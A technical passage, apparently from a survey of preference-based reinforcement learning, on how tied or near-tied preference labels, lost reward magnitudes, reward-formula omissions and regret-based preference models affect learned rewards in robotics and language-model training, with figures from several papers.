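The oracles used by Christiano's and Ibarz's groups keep ties. *B-Pref* is less clear because it contains two conflicting rules. Read literally, its equation for the oracle counts every exact tie as a win for the second segment. Its full algorithm declares a tie only if the gap between returns is smaller than a threshold, which is zero for the oracle. An exact tie therefore goes on to the Bradley-Terry step, where each segment has a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever the value of β.

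The same thing can happen with the Equal teacher, because its threshold depends on the agent's average return. Until the agent earns its first reward, that threshold is also zero and every pair gets a random winner. This would seldom have mattered in Lee and colleagues' experiments, which used dense rewards, but it is worth checking for when using the benchmark's algorithm on a task with sparse rewards.

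If the order of the pair is random, always choosing the second segment is no better than tossing a coin. But if the program puts newer segments second, for example, the labels will favour newer behaviour for no reason.

When ties are broken at random, half of the labels give a gradient of sigmoid$(d) - 1$ and half give sigmoid$(d)$, which average to the sigmoid$(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}$ that a tie label gives. The two rules would therefore lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but with 500 labels a neural network can memorise the arbitrary ones. Its loss then drops far below 0.627, which looks like good learning but means that the model predicts false differences between worthless clips.

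Language-model developers often drop ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites two examples. Llama 3's developers discarded pairs of similar responses before training with DPO, and Qwen2's developers paired only the responses that a reward model ranked highest and lowest.

Chen and colleagues tested this practice on translation. For each source sentence, a language model wrote 32 translations and an automatic metric scored them. The researchers took the best and worst as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. They broke the tie by marking the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to DPO's training data lowered the quality of the translations. Adding near-ties also hurt DPO on a summarisation task.

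Dropping ties gave better translations, but the model did not learn to score tied translations similarly. DPO implies a reward for each response, based on how much more likely training has made it. On new pairs of Chinese-to-English translations, the model trained only on clear pairs gave an average reward gap of 8.2 when one translation was clearly better. On tied pairs the average gap was 0.7, but the standard deviation was 13.2, so the model often strongly preferred one of two nearly equal translations. After training with broken ties, that standard deviation fell to 4.8, but the average gap on clear pairs also fell, to 2.4.

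*B-Pref* found that the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the oracle on a robot task, Quadruped walking. Lee and colleagues describe the Skip teacher as dropping pairs with similar behaviour, but in the algorithm it drops pairs in which both returns are low. The two descriptions partly overlap. If rewards are never negative and both returns are below 3, the returns also differ by less than 3, so the Equal teacher would call the pair a tie. But the Skip teacher names a winner between two high-return segments that are almost identical.

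A plausible reason is that the oracle gives a full-strength label to even the smallest difference between two bad attempts at walking. Lee and colleagues didn't test this, and they report the advantage only for hard tasks such as Quadruped. A related experiment on the same task suggests that queries that end in ties can still be useful. The Equal teacher declared more ties when the algorithm chose the pairs about which the reward model was least certain than when the algorithm chose pairs at random, yet the agents earned higher returns.

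### Small differences and lost magnitudes

In Enduro, the player earns points continuously at a rate that depends on the car's speed. Two clips that look almost the same can therefore differ by one point, and the oracle gives that pair the same label as a pair in which one car crashes. Ibarz and colleagues attribute Enduro's high loss to these labels. The reward model couldn't distinguish many similar clips, but it learned that crashes are bad, and its rewards correlated closely with the game's score. The reward model was mostly unaffected by tiny differences here, but that might change with a larger network or fewer important events in the data.

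Comparisons also lose the size of large differences. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 11 and 100 points. An oracle's labels give only their order, so a reward model that scores them 1, 2 and 3 fits every comparison. Now suppose an agent can take 11 points for certain or gamble on an even chance of 10 or 100. The gamble averages 55 points, five times the safe option. Under the learned reward, both are worth 2, so the agent has no reason to gamble.

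Comparing segments that contain several rewards can recover some information about reward size. If the judge prefers one reward of 100 to nine rewards of 10, but prefers ten rewards of 11 to the single 100, then the large reward must be worth more than nine of the 10s and less than ten of the 11s. The reward model can learn this only if such pairs happen to come up. A judge's mistakes also give information about size if they become less frequent as the gap between segments grows, but the algorithm needs many labels on similar pairs to measure the error rate. Asking people how much better one segment is would be more direct.

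Losing reward magnitudes may have lowered an agent's score in Seaquest, a submarine game where the player can shoot enemies or collect divers and bring them to the surface for a large reward. Ibarz and colleagues report that preferences failed to capture the difference in size between these rewards. Their agent scored about 500 points, while one trained on the true reward scored 12,400. Most of that gap may have other causes. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of each game with a small penalty, so an agent that stayed underwater lost little and gained more time to shoot. Their agent also received labels on less than 1% of its experience, while the other agent received every reward.

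Ties based on a threshold restore a little of the lost information. With a threshold of 5 points, 10 against 11 is a tie and 10 against 100 isn't. But tied segments aren't necessarily equal, and treating them as equal can lead to contradictions. If three segments are worth 10, 13 and 16 points, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first. A reward model that gives equal totals to the segments in each tied pair must also give equal totals to the first and third, so it can't reproduce that preference.

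If each of the three pairs appears equally often, the loss is lowest when neighbouring segments are about 0.76 apart in reward, a compromise in which the reward model gives the 16-point segment an 82% chance of beating the 10-point one. In this example the near-ties keep the gap finite, because error-free strict labels put no limit on the scale of the rewards.

### Models with a third outcome

The Bradley-Terry model gives no probability to a tie, so the label (0.5, 0.5) is a workaround. Statisticians proposed two extensions decades ago. Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, assumes that a judge can't perceive differences below some threshold $\alpha$. With $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, it gives

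$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + \nu e^{-d}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu^2 - 1}{(1 + \nu e^{-d})(1 + \nu e^{d})}$$

Davidson's version, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-d/2}}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}$$

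In both models, a larger $\nu$ means more ties. Rao-Kupper reduces to the Bradley-Terry model at $\nu = 1$, and Davidson at $\nu = 0$. Chen and colleagues assumed that two equally good responses tie half the time, which requires $\nu = 3$ in Rao-Kupper and $\nu = 1$ in Davidson. The table gives the chances of "first", "tie" and "second" at those values.

| Gap $d$ | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
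|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, –, 50% | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 0.8 | 69%, –, 31% | 43%, 44%, 13% | 36%, 48%, 16% |
| 5 | 99.3%, –, 0.7% | 98%, 2%, 0.2% | 85%, 14%, 0.6% |

The Davidson model allows many more ties at large gaps than the Rao-Kupper model. Unlike Rao-Kupper, it also keeps the Bradley-Terry ratio between the chances of winning and losing, $e^{d}$. As the gap grows, the strength with which an unexpected tie pulls the totals together approaches 1 in the Rao-Kupper model but only 0.5 in the Davidson model.

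With $\nu = 1$, the Davidson model leads to the same rewards as the old workaround of labelling ties (0.5, 0.5), except that they are twice as large. Its probability of a win simplifies to sigmoid$(d/2)^2$ and its probability of a tie to $2\,\text{sigmoid}(d/2)\,\text{sigmoid}(-d/2)$. Two Bradley-Terry judges would produce the same probabilities if they voted independently, each responding to half the gap, and a split vote counted as a tie. Apart from a constant, the Davidson loss is twice the ordinary loss with ties labelled (0.5, 0.5), evaluated at a gap of $d/2$. Using (0.5, 0.5) labels therefore in effect assumes that equally good segments tie half the time.

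Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO and added the tied pairs to the training data. The drop in quality that they had seen with broken ties disappeared. The new versions performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the original language model. The gain was therefore less drift for the same quality. The trained models were also better at recognising ties among new translations:

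| Training method | Rule for classifying pairs | Clear pairs correct | Ties correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO, ties broken | Rao-Kupper | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao-Kupper version | Rao-Kupper | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| DPO, ties dropped | Davidson | 84.4% | 46.3% | 65.3% |
| DPO, ties broken | Davidson | 59.1% | 82.8% | 71.0% |
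| Davidson version | Davidson | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

Plain DPO was trained on the tied pairs with a winner marked in each, so these experiments compare an explicit tie with a forced choice. Because the Davidson version is equivalent to (0.5, 0.5) labels on a different scale, its success suggests that recording the tie mattered more than the new formula.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what a forced choice does to the size of the rewards. They assume that people follow the Rao-Kupper model and pick at random when they would rather declare a tie. If a Bradley-Terry model then fits the forced answers perfectly, its gap $\hat{d}$ is smaller than the true gap $d$:

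$$\hat{d} = d + \log \frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-d}}{1 + \nu^2 + 2\nu e^{-d}}$$

With $\nu = 3$, a true gap of 0.8 shrinks to 0.61 (a 24% loss), while a gap of 5 shrinks to 4.5 (10%). The reduction never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.51 here. Since small gaps shrink by a larger proportion than large ones, multiplying all the rewards by a constant can't undo the error. Some people who would declare a tie may still lean slightly towards the better response, which would make the error smaller.

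Liu, Ge and Zhu used this formula to adjust DPO's loss on a public dataset of forced choices. For a very small language model, accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 53% to 60% at the best setting of $\nu$. With a larger model, other language models judging the responses preferred the adjusted version's in 56% and 54% of the pairs for which they named a winner.

They also had two language models look for ties in the same dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. One found 847 and the other 3,553, so model judges can differ greatly in what they count as equal. Training with an explicit tie outcome had its largest advantage over plain DPO when the training data consisted only of ties. Plain DPO also learns from the least reliable labels in that setting, so the advantage may come as much from avoiding bad data as from learning from the ties. Neither paper tested ties labelled by people.

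### A separate loss for ties

For robots, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Type Preference Learning*, leave the Bradley-Terry model unchanged and give ties their own loss, the squared difference between the two predicted rewards:

$$L = L_{\text{strict}} + w \,\cdot\, \text{average of } d^2 \text{ over the ties}$$

The gradient of the squared loss has magnitude $2wd$, which keeps growing with the gap $d$, while the gradient from a (0.5, 0.5) label levels off at 0.5. At the usual weight of $w = 0.05$, the squared loss has the smaller gradient until the gap exceeds about 5. The method also averages the ties separately from the strict preferences, so 452 ties carry no more total weight than 50 would.

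Liu, Xu and colleagues added this loss to four existing methods, including PEBBLE, and tested them on ten simulated tasks with 200 to 1,000 queries each. *B-Pref*'s Equal teacher supplied the labels. Returns rose by an average of 27% on eight of the tasks. They report the other two separately because the percentages were enormous, at 40,490% and 3,188%. The actual returns are more informative:

| Method | Point mass, before → after | Hopper, before → after |
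|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 1.3 → 677 | 0.2 → 20 |
| RUNE | 1.1 → 165 | 3.0 → 15 |
| MRN | 1.6 → 718 | 3.9 → 20 |
| SeqRank | 0.8 → 414 | 28 → 43 |
| Trained on the true reward | 897 | 254 |

In the point-mass task, the agent has to move a ball to a target. Fewer than 5% of the labels were strict preferences, so 400 queries produced fewer than 20. The original methods earned almost no reward, and using the ties made the task learnable. The percentage gain was also very large on Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop, but the agents still earned less than a fifth as much as an agent trained on the true reward.

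Across the ten tasks, the gain tended to be larger when ties were more common. This fits the information calculation above, although learning from ties alone worked less well than learning from strict preferences alone. Raising the weight to 1 slightly reduced performance. The paper compares its method with earlier ones, which it describes as largely ignoring ties. The results therefore show that ties are useful, but not that a squared loss is better than the usual (0.5, 0.5) label. Each average comes from only five runs, and the spread was often large.

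### Choosing pairs that are easier to tell apart

Another approach is to ask about fewer near-ties. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, first checked how often people mislabel close pairs. They labelled 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips at each of several differences in return. The smaller the difference, the less often their labels matched the environment reward. They knew the tasks well and had written instructions that resembled the reward function, so other people might make more mistakes.

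Mu and colleagues also argue that asking about the pairs on which several reward models disagree most makes the problem worse. Suppose two reward models' estimates of the reward gap between two segments differ by 2. If the true gap is 0 and they estimate 1 and −1, they give the first segment a 73% and a 27% chance of winning. If the true gap is 5 and they estimate 6 and 4, the chances are 99.8% and 98.2%. The estimates are equally far apart in both cases, but the predicted chances differ much more on the near-tie. Mu and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for reward models whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every segment.

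S-EPOA works as follows:

1. Before any queries, the agent practises without a task and learns a range of distinct behaviours, called skills. A numerical code $z$ selects the skill.
2. A separate network estimates the total reward that each skill would earn under the current reward model.
3. The algorithm draws random pairs of segments from different skills and scores each pair by multiplying two terms. One grows with the difference between the skills' estimated rewards and the other with the disagreement between reward models.
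4. It sends the highest-scoring pairs to the judge.

To test this, Mu and colleagues wrote a scripted teacher that labels close pairs at random. A pair is close if the returns of the complete runs its segments came from differ by less than a fraction ε of the agent's recent average return. The table gives the share of pairs that were not close when ε was 0.3.

| Task | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by S-EPOA |
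|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 32.7% | 48.4% |
| Walker run | 24.5% | 46.5% |
| Quadruped walk | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Quadruped run | 25.5% | 28.6% |

Even with S-EPOA, more than half of the labels were random guesses. The improvement was large on two tasks and small on the two with four-legged robots. S-EPOA had a higher average return than SURF, a method that adds artificial labels to a small set of labels. The averages were 444 and 404 with 500 queries, 507 and 488 with 2,000, and 569 and 468 with 10,000, but S-EPOA's standard deviation with 10,000 queries was 197.

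Some of S-EPOA's gain has little to do with close pairs. Its agent practised for at least 500,000 steps before the first query, compared with 9,000 for PEBBLE, and this improved results considerably even when the algorithm chose pairs by disagreement. S-EPOA also learned faster when the teacher never guessed.

These findings seem to conflict with *B-Pref*, where choosing uncertain pairs produced more ties but better agents. The results differ because *B-Pref*'s Equal teacher records a close pair as a tie, which is accurate and useful, while S-EPOA's teacher guesses. Whether near-ties are worth asking about therefore depends largely on whether the judge can answer "equal".

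### When every answer gets the same score

Language-model training has its own version of the sparse-reward problem. GRPO, which trains directly on a checker's scores, samples a group of answers to one question and compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If every answer is right or every answer is wrong, all scores equal the mean and the numerator is zero. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. DPO can't learn from such a group either, because the group yields no preference pair.

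If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent answers is uniform (all correct or all wrong) with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 5% success rate, this probability is 90.5% for two answers, the same figure as for the clips above, 66% for eight and 44% for sixteen. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are uniform. Using larger groups and problems of medium difficulty therefore wastes fewer samples.

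A uniform group is a greater loss than a tie between two segments. A reward model can still use a tie to learn that two different-looking segments deserve similar totals, but GRPO has no reward model to adjust.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes magnitudes, as comparisons do. Two answers that score 10 and 11 get values of −1 and 1, and so do two that score 10 and 100.

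## Behaviour that the reward does not describe

An environment reward is a hand-written formula that leaves things out. Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, earns reward for keeping its torso high and upright and for moving forward at a target speed. The formula doesn't cover how it uses its legs. When Lee and colleagues trained an agent directly on this reward, it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. An oracle teacher computes its labels from the same formula, so they can't consistently favour walking on two legs.

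The general argument has four steps:

1. A reward-derived label depends on the two segments only through their summed rewards.
2. If two behaviours earn the same sum, the labels don't rank one above the other.
3. If a flaw earns extra reward, the labels favour the segments that contain it.
4. A reward model fitted to these labels can therefore at best recover the original reward's ordering, including its flaws.

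### How well the argument holds

The labels depend on summed rewards by construction. *B-Pref*'s other teachers add thresholds, discounting and random errors, but none of these accounts for anything people value that the reward omits. Experimenters can also change the reward formula before computing the labels. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large torques from their robot tasks because people judging clips can't see torques. The labels then followed the new formula, which had omissions of its own.

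When the oracle compares a clip of one-legged walking with a clip of two-legged walking, it usually labels one as better, because exact ties are rare with a dense reward. But if both gaits earn about the same reward on average, each is preferred about half the time, so the labels contain no consistent preference between them.

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar environment returns. The paper interprets this as a sign of preferences that the reward doesn't capture, but careless rating could produce the same pattern.

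To see when a flaw leads to a wrong label, suppose that people care about $G + q$, where $G$ is a segment's summed reward and $q$ is the value of everything the reward omits. If the first segment has the higher $G$, the oracle prefers it, and this is wrong whenever

$$q^2 - q^1 > G^1 - G^2$$

Suppose a one-legged segment earns 48 and a two-legged one earns 46, and people would give up 10 points of reward for a natural gait. They would choose the two-legged segment, but the oracle labels the one-legged segment as better. It makes the same mistake on every similar pair, so more labels only reinforce the mistake. A filter such as RIME's does not flag these labels, because they agree with one another.

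### Whether a learned reward can improve on the original

The conclusion seems to conflict with the slight advantage that 1,400 oracle labels had over the true reward in Christiano's robot tasks, perhaps because the learned reward was "better shaped". Shaping means adding intermediate rewards that guide the agent towards a goal. A standard form uses a score $\Phi$ for each state and adds the change in that score:

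$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. If a robot earns reward only for pressing a switch, $\Phi$ could be the negative of its distance from the switch, so that each step closer earns a small reward. Without discounting, the added terms cancel over a complete run, except for the values of $\Phi$ at the start and end. If all runs start in the same state and end with the same value of $\Phi$, every policy gains the same amount, so the agent learns faster without any change to which policy is best.

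A fitted reward model needn't have exactly this form, so it can also change which policy is best. However, Christiano's group measured the improvement in true reward, so the result shows only that the learned reward made the original goal easier to reach. If both gaits can earn the maximum, a shaped reward might lead Walker to the two-legged one by luck, since nothing in the labels favours it. The agent therefore can't learn a preference for that gait from the labels, but not every agent will necessarily show the flaw.

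### Three kinds of omission

Rewards can omit a quality, a constraint or the whole goal, and these omissions have different consequences:

| What the reward omits | Example | Effect on reward-derived labels |
|---|---|---|
| A quality, such as gait or style | Walker reaches the maximum score on one leg | They ignore the quality, or favour its absence if that earns more |
| A harm or a constraint | A robot relieves a patient's itch but presses dangerously hard | They favour the harmful segment if it earns more |
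| The goal itself | A hopping robot has to do a backflip | They favour hopping, because the benchmark rewards that |

A designer can trade off a quality of the agent's behaviour against speed or success, but the agent should not break a constraint for any amount of reward. If no reward describes the goal itself, an oracle can't supply suitable labels, and there is no score for evaluating the agent.

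The first two omissions occur in current benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes the reward and improves it by trial and error. On the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the paper's authors watched the policies and judged all nine unnatural.

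To check whether the training had caused the problem, the team also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the problem was in the benchmark's reward formula. In a task where a robot scratches a patient's itch, a high-scoring policy at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. These experiments didn't use preference labels, but an oracle that used the same rewards to label preferences would favour the same behaviour.

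### Behaviour taught by people

Human labels can supply what the formula lacks. Lee and colleagues used 200 human comparisons to train Walker to walk on both legs. They and Christiano and colleagues also taught several behaviours for which the benchmarks had no reward:

| Behaviour | Taught by | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walks on two legs | Lee's group | 200 |
| A four-legged robot waves a front leg | Lee's group | 200 |
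| A cart swings a pole | Lee's group | 50 |
| A one-legged robot does a backflip | Lee's group | 50 |
| The same type of robot does repeated backflips | Christiano's group | 900 |
| A two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, moves forward on one leg | Christiano's group | 800 |
| A car in Enduro keeps level with other cars | Christiano's group | About 1,300 |

Moving on one leg is a flaw in Walker and the goal in Half-Cheetah only because people wanted different behaviour in each. In Enduro, people wanted the car to stay level with other cars, which conflicts with the game's score because the score rewards speed. An oracle using that score would prefer a car that overtakes. After 4 million frames of play, the agent stayed almost exactly even with other moving cars for much of each run, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

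These demonstrations are limited evidence. In both papers, the authors gave the labels themselves, so they knew the method and exactly what they wanted. They also judged success by eye and showed it in videos and still frames, without ratings from independent viewers. Lee's group could steer the result, for instance by making the four-legged robot wave a different leg, so luck is a less likely explanation.

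The Walker comparison also lacks a control. The one-legged agent learned from the full reward, while the two-legged one learned from 200 human labels. Lee's group doesn't report training a third agent on 200 oracle labels, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the human judgements. If the argument above is right, those labels would have favoured neither gait consistently.

### When one reward makes the labels and scores the agent

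Scoring an agent with the same reward that labelled its data is a fair test of whether an algorithm can recover a known reward, but a poor way to compare human labels with reward-derived ones, because it assumes that the reward is right.

The one-legged Walker already has the maximum score, so no other gait can beat it. A two-legged agent could also earn the maximum, but its better gait would not raise its score. If it earns 950 points out of 1,000, it scores 5% lower on the benchmark, even if everyone who watches it prefers its gait.

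Checking individual labels against the reward has the same problem, because it counts any choice of the lower-reward clip as an error, even if the person had a good reason for it. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García et al., 2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot arm opening a window. They saw each clip's total reward, but only as a rough guide, because people don't judge by reward alone. The final agents' score was how often they opened the window, which doesn't measure how they moved.

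A backflip experiment shows how far a reward can diverge from a count of successes. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (Gandhi, Oates and colleagues, 2019) used the handwritten backflip reward from Christiano's group to train one agent and to score two others. One of those two learned from human ratings of how similar it was to a video, and the other learned from human comparisons.

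| Training signal | Human judgements | Backflip reward | Backflips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten reward | None | 19,860 | 2 |
| Similarity to a video | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |
| Comparisons | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |

The agent trained on the handwritten reward scored nearly six times as much as the one that imitated the video, but both completed two backflips. The handwritten reward also increases with height and rotation speed, which a count of flips does not measure. Neither the score nor the count measures how good the flips looked. Gandhi and colleagues counted the flips by hand and reported each agent's best result, so a difference between one flip and two is weak evidence about the methods.

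The experiment also shows that the claim "no reward exists" is often too strong. Someone can usually write a reward formula for a new goal, but the formula may not match what people want.

### Other ways to judge the final behaviour

A success rate is the simplest alternative. It shows when an agent collects reward without finishing the task, such as by holding its gripper near a button but never pressing it. It doesn't record how the agent succeeded, though. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) notes that policies with similar success rates can behave very differently, so its raters judged success and human-likeness separately.

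*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) combined several measures for a simulated robot that drives around obstacles. The robot trained on the sum of the environment reward and a reward learned from 350 human comparisons. Three people then compared pairs of its routes without knowing which policy had produced each route. The table gives the results for the larger of two weights on the learned reward.

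| What the human reward model learned from | Success rate | Obstacle clearance | Preferred by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 65.0% | 1.78 | 23.1% |
| Preferences and stated reasons | 68.3% | 2.01 | 66.6% |
| Preferences, with a penalty on large or uneven rewards | 81.7% | 2.05 | 81.8% |
| All of these | 73.3% | 2.18 | 80.0% |

Adding reasons raised the success rate by only three percentage points, but it raised the raters' preference by more than 43 points. The success rate alone does not show most of this improvement. The bottom two methods differ by eight points in success, yet the raters liked them almost equally. With only three raters, small differences in the last column mean little, but the preference gain from adding reasons is large.

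Human ratings are also useful when methods train on different rewards, because those rewards aren't comparable across methods. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses ratings on a five-point scale for this reason. Participants read the task description, watch four policies in random order, and are asked not to favour one way of moving if several satisfy the task.

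People can also misjudge behaviour when they assess it by eye. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a volunteer who had to pick the fastest of several simulated humanoids from videos. The volunteer judged speed by how quickly each robot left the picture. Because two of the robots ran in slightly different directions, the volunteer chose one with a score of 4.5 over one with 5.9. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of task completion had a correlation of 0.78 with benchmark scores on robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient, partly because viewers can't see how hard the robot is pressing.

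A held-out criterion, meaning a measurement not used to produce the labels, can cover such cases. The itch-scratching benchmark has a separate reward for the patient's preferences, and the policy that pressed too hard scored poorly on it. Obstacle clearance would do the same for a robot whose labels came only from its speed. But the designer has to think of the criterion first, so these checks can miss a harm that nobody anticipated.

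### Separate labels for safety

A known constraint can also go into the training data. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) combines preference labels with labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe. Suppose one drone segment earns 12 points but breaks a safety limit, and another earns 10 and stays within it. The preference label favours the first segment without recording the violation, which the safety label records.

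Their method, PreSA, learns from fixed recordings and doesn't fit a reward model:

1. It trains a reference policy to imitate the recordings.
2. It gives each segment a score $\psi$, which is higher the more the new policy favours that segment's actions compared with the reference policy.
3. It adjusts the new policy so that preferred segments get higher scores than the segments they beat.
4. It also uses the score to classify segments as safe or unsafe. With $y = 1$ for a safe segment, $y = -1$ for an unsafe one and $z$ for the average score, the probability of the correct label is $\text{sigmoid}(y(\psi - z))$.
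5. It requires the average of this probability to reach a threshold $\delta$, and gives safety more weight during training whenever the policy falls short.

Policies trained on the preferences alone tended to earn relatively high rewards, because those labels did not penalise unsafe behaviour. Varying $\delta$ shows the effect of the safety labels. The table below covers two simulated tasks, and a cost above 1 breaks the safety limit.

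| $\delta$ | BallRun: reward | BallRun: cost | DroneCircle: reward | DroneCircle: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 1.94 | 0.60 | 2.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 1.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

On DroneCircle, the strictest setting cut the safety cost by two-thirds, bringing it within the limit, and lowered the reward by 10%. On BallRun, improving safety lowered the reward by almost half. Both changes would look like failures in an evaluation that measured only reward.

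When Gong and colleagues dropped every preference pair whose preferred segment was unsafe, average reward on eight tasks fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. The discarded pairs had also contained information about how to do the task.

Safety labels didn't reliably produce safe agents with PreSA, which exceeded the safety limit on 7 of 38 tasks. Its average cost on the SafetyGym tasks was 0.78 for the ten in the paper's main results but 1.23 for all 21.

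In these tests, a program computed the preference labels from the benchmark's reward, and the safety labels from the benchmark's cost function and a limit for each task. The benchmark's designers had therefore already written down the constraint. If the cost function counts collisions but not dangerous near misses, the safety labels won't reflect near misses either.

Gong and colleagues also ran a small test with human labels on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. People labelled task performance and safety separately, and in another round they gave a single overall preference covering both. Evaluators who didn't know which method they were watching judged 85% of PreSA's runs safe, compared with 77% for a method trained on the overall preferences. With about 30 runs per task, the gap is roughly five runs out of 60. PreSA also received three judgements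 on each pair instead of one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information.

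## Equal reward, unequal decisions

Suppose an agent in a grid loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so a label derived from reward is a tie. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) expect most people to prefer the first segment. They propose that people judge how good the agent's decisions were as well as how much reward it collected during the segment.

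Unlike the reward for Walker, this reward leaves nothing out, since an agent that maximises it takes the shortest route. The label doesn't reflect the difference because the clip ends before the wrong turn has lowered the agent's reward. This can happen in any task whose reward stays constant until the end, such as chess or football.

### Partial return, regret and advantage

Partial return, written $G(\sigma)$ below, counts only the rewards within a segment's $H$ steps. Regret also depends on what the agent could have done instead. Write $V^*(s)$ for the total reward that the best policy would earn on average from state $s$ onwards. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the best policy. The optimal advantage is the difference between them, and regret adds up the shortfalls:

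$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s), \qquad \text{regret}(\sigma) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The best action in a state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one.

Suppose the grid is a corridor and the agent starts three cells from the goal, so $V^*$ is −3. A step towards the goal gives a reward of −1 and leaves two more steps, so $Q^*$ is −3 and the advantage is 0. A step away gives the same reward but leaves four more steps, so $Q^*$ is −5 and the advantage is −2, because the agent has wasted that step and needs another to undo it.

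| Segment | Distance from the goal | Partial return | Advantages | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards | 3 → 2 → 1 | −2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| One towards, one back | 3 → 2 → 3 | −2 | 0, −2 | 2 |
| Standing still | 3 → 3 → 3 | −2 | −1, −1 | 2 |
| Two steps away | 3 → 4 → 5 | −2 | −2, −2 | 4 |

The regret preference model uses the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret in place of summed reward. It predicts a 98% chance that a judge prefers the first segment to the last, while the partial return model predicts 50%.

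If every action has a predictable result, regret simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\,G(\sigma) + V^*(\text{end})\,\right]$$

For the last row, this is −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4. Regret therefore corrects the partial return for where the segment starts and ends. To illustrate the correction, Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a brick wall with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost points so far, so partial return favours the first.

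The two accounts agree if nothing is random and both segments run from the same state to the end of the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates labels on complete trajectories, on the grounds that partial-return labels on shorter segments don't match human judgements.

Partial return and regret also differ when outcomes are random. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but buying it was a bad decision if tickets lose money on average, so its regret is positive. A third measure, the change in expected return, is $G(\sigma) + V^*(\text{end}) - V^*(\text{start})$. It includes luck, so the winning ticket scores well on it. Without randomness, it equals regret with the sign flipped.

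### What unlimited labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues also compare what an algorithm could learn from each kind of judge with unlimited data. They call a preference model identifiable if the labels always determine which policies are best. They prove that regret is identifiable under these conditions:

1. Every possible pair of segments of a fixed length appears infinitely often.
2. The judge prefers the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and chooses each equally often if their regrets are equal.
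3. The algorithm assumes the same preference model as the judge and can represent any reward function and discount factor.

The reward function that best fits the labels then has the same best policies as the true one, though its numbers may differ. The proof works because a segment has zero regret only if every action in it was optimal, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state.

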